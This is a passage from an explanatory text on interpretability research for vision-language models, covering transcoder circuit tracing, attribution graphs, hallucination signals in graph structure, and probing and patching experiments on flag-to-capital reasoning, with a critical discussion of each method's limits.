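How information travels may also depend on the task. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes a study in which Salazar and colleagues swapped internal states between pairs of examples. Recognising objects relied on the image tokens, while judgements about space used visual information that had moved to the question tokens.

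### Following the steps with circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is an attempt to reconstruct the path from the image to the predicted word, using transcoders and attribution graphs. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma-3-4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*.

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it takes the input to a layer's feedforward network and predicts that network's output:

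f = ReLU(Ex + b)

output ≈ Df + c

Here x is the input vector, f is the list of feature activations, and E, D, b and c are learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Yang and colleagues keep only the 48 largest activations. The features approximate what the layer does to the vector, whereas an autoencoder's features describe only what the vector contains.

An attribution graph connects these features for one particular input. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. Error nodes account for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. The strength of a connection is

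source's activation × effect of one unit of the source on the target

To make this exact, the method holds the attention patterns and the other non-linear parts of the model at their values for this input. The rest of the calculation is then linear, so the connections into a feature add up to its total input. With made-up numbers, a "planet" feature with an activation of 2 and an effect of 0.4 per unit of activation would give a "Mars" feature 0.8 units of input. A "reddish" feature with an activation of 1 and an effect of 0.3 per unit would add 0.3, for a total of 1.1.

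Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". In the resulting graph, visual tokens activate general visual features for planets, which feed into more specific ones. These lead to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance, and this feature contributes most to the logit of "Mars". Some planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither.

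To test this path, the researchers also traced a picture of the Earth with the same text. Then, in the run with the picture of Mars, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on those found for the Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth-related concepts, as expected from the graph. This supports the claim that the model reasons in steps, because changing a middle step altered the later ones.

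In another case, the model was asked how many fingers were in a picture of a six-fingered hand and answered "5". The graph contained no feature for six objects, and the logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits. A direct path led from the image through visual features for hands and the number five to the answer. The model apparently associated hands with five and did not count. A concept list for the token "5" might well have correctly included "hand", but it would not have shown whether the model counted.

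This explanation is less certain than the one for Mars. The graph may lack a feature for six because the visual encoder did not pass on information about the extra finger, the language model did not use it, or the transcoders did not learn such a feature.

The method has other limits too:

- Fixing the attention patterns means the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the model attended to those positions.
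- Yang and colleagues intervened on a version of the model in which transcoders replace the feedforward networks. The original model might react differently.
- People interpret the features and group them by hand, and the results are mostly individual examples from one model.
- In calculations such as additions, the researchers found it hard to tell features that carry out the calculation from features that represent its result.

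It also takes far more computation than learning a "dog" dictionary. Computing a graph for a simple question takes about 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, and collecting examples to interpret roughly 1,000 features takes another 20 hours of processor time.

### Grounded and hallucinated words

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) used the same Gemma model to study which caption words depend on the image. They trained new transcoders with 40,960 features per layer, and sparse autoencoders of the same size for comparison. For nouns and adjectives in captions, they used the features to estimate how much each image patch contributed to the word, then removed up to ten of the highest-scoring patches.

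In the published examples, removing the patches selected with transcoders usually lowered the word's probability more than removing those selected with autoencoders. The paper gives no average over many images, so it's unclear how large or consistent the advantage is.

As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with questions that do not need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect, which shows that the method does not produce a false effect when the image is irrelevant. But removing any ten patches would probably make no difference to 20 + 30, so the control barely tests whether the method finds the right patches for a caption word. Removing random patches, or the patches for another word in the same caption, would be a better test.

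They also looked for signs of hallucination in the shape of the graphs. They used 150 of the model's answers from HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. Three of the five measures differed significantly:

| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance between connected tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
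| Spread of activation over features (entropy) | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the most active feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

These differences are small. A simple classifier that used all five measures reached an AUC of 0.68. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives about 0.5, though the paper's random classifier got 0.55. The result is some evidence that hallucinated answers involve different internal paths, but the classifier can't reliably identify individual hallucinations.

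The labels also apply to whole answers. If an answer correctly mentions a bench and a tree but invents a dog, all of it counts as hallucinated. The study therefore can't show how the path to an invented "dog" differs from the path to a correct one, which an explanation of "dog" would need.

Only 4 of the 40,960 features were active for just one token, while about half were active for between 21 and 100. This makes it harder to give each step in a graph a short and accurate name. A feature that responds to many tokens could still have a clear meaning, though, as a feature for dogs could respond to "dog", "puppy" and "leash".

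### Reading the model just before it answers

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reads the position just before the answer instead of tracing every connection. Parekh and colleagues use the same kind of position, but this paper reads it at every layer and with different questions about the same image.

The main experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B and 100 scenes from COCO. Each scene had three objects and three questions. Each question identified a different object by its colour, position or surroundings, without naming it. A layer passed for a scene if the name of the requested object ranked above the other two names for all three questions. With random rankings, a layer would pass for about 1 of 27 scenes.

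The pass rate was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in later ones. It rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the scene, so most of the rise came from the picture, not from hints in the questions. The model's internal state therefore depends on the question as well as the image.

In one scene, a dog stood in the foreground and a cat sat far away next to a tree. With a neutral question, "dog" was the most readable of the three words. When the question asked what was in the distance, "cat" and "tree" became more readable, "tree" several layers before "cat", and the model answered "cat". This order might mean that the model used the tree to find the cat, but readouts alone can't establish that.

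The researchers therefore also changed the model's internal state to see how its answer would change. In one test, they showed the model the Canadian flag and asked it to name the country's capital. When they replaced the part of its state related to Canada with the corresponding part from a run with the Australian flag, the answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". They had excluded the names of capitals when choosing which directions to replace, which makes it less likely that they inserted the answer directly. However, the directions for related words can overlap, so the replacement may still have included some information about the capital.

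The result depended on how the researchers represented the country. Five directions per country, chosen by the contrast method, were enough to redirect nearly every answer across the flags they tested. Using about eight directions per country for the country's name and its variants redirected fewer than half. Directions chosen by a concept's name can therefore miss much of what the model uses.

Two further tests asked whether the model needed the country information:

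- **Sufficiency:** Starting from a run with a grey image, which the model gets wrong, insert the country information from the run with the flag. Does the model now answer correctly?
- **Necessity:** Starting from the run with the flag, replace the country information with what the model had for the grey image. Does the model now get it wrong?

With up to 35 directions per country, the country information was enough for the model to recover about 85% of the capitals, but it was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases. Usually the model could produce the right capital from this information, but also without it. The model may have had another way to find the answer, or the selected directions may have captured only one of several copies of the information.

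The paper repeated the tests on nine models from three families. In each family, the larger models depended less on the selected country information. If the same is true of other concepts, removing a single concept may reveal less about how a larger model reaches its answers.

These interventions are better evidence about reasoning than a concept list, but they cover a narrow task. Each flag belongs to one country, and each country has a well-known capital, whereas many combinations of features could lead the model to predict "dog". The country swaps also changed every layer of the language model, so they show that the model can get from a country to its capital, but not at which layer.
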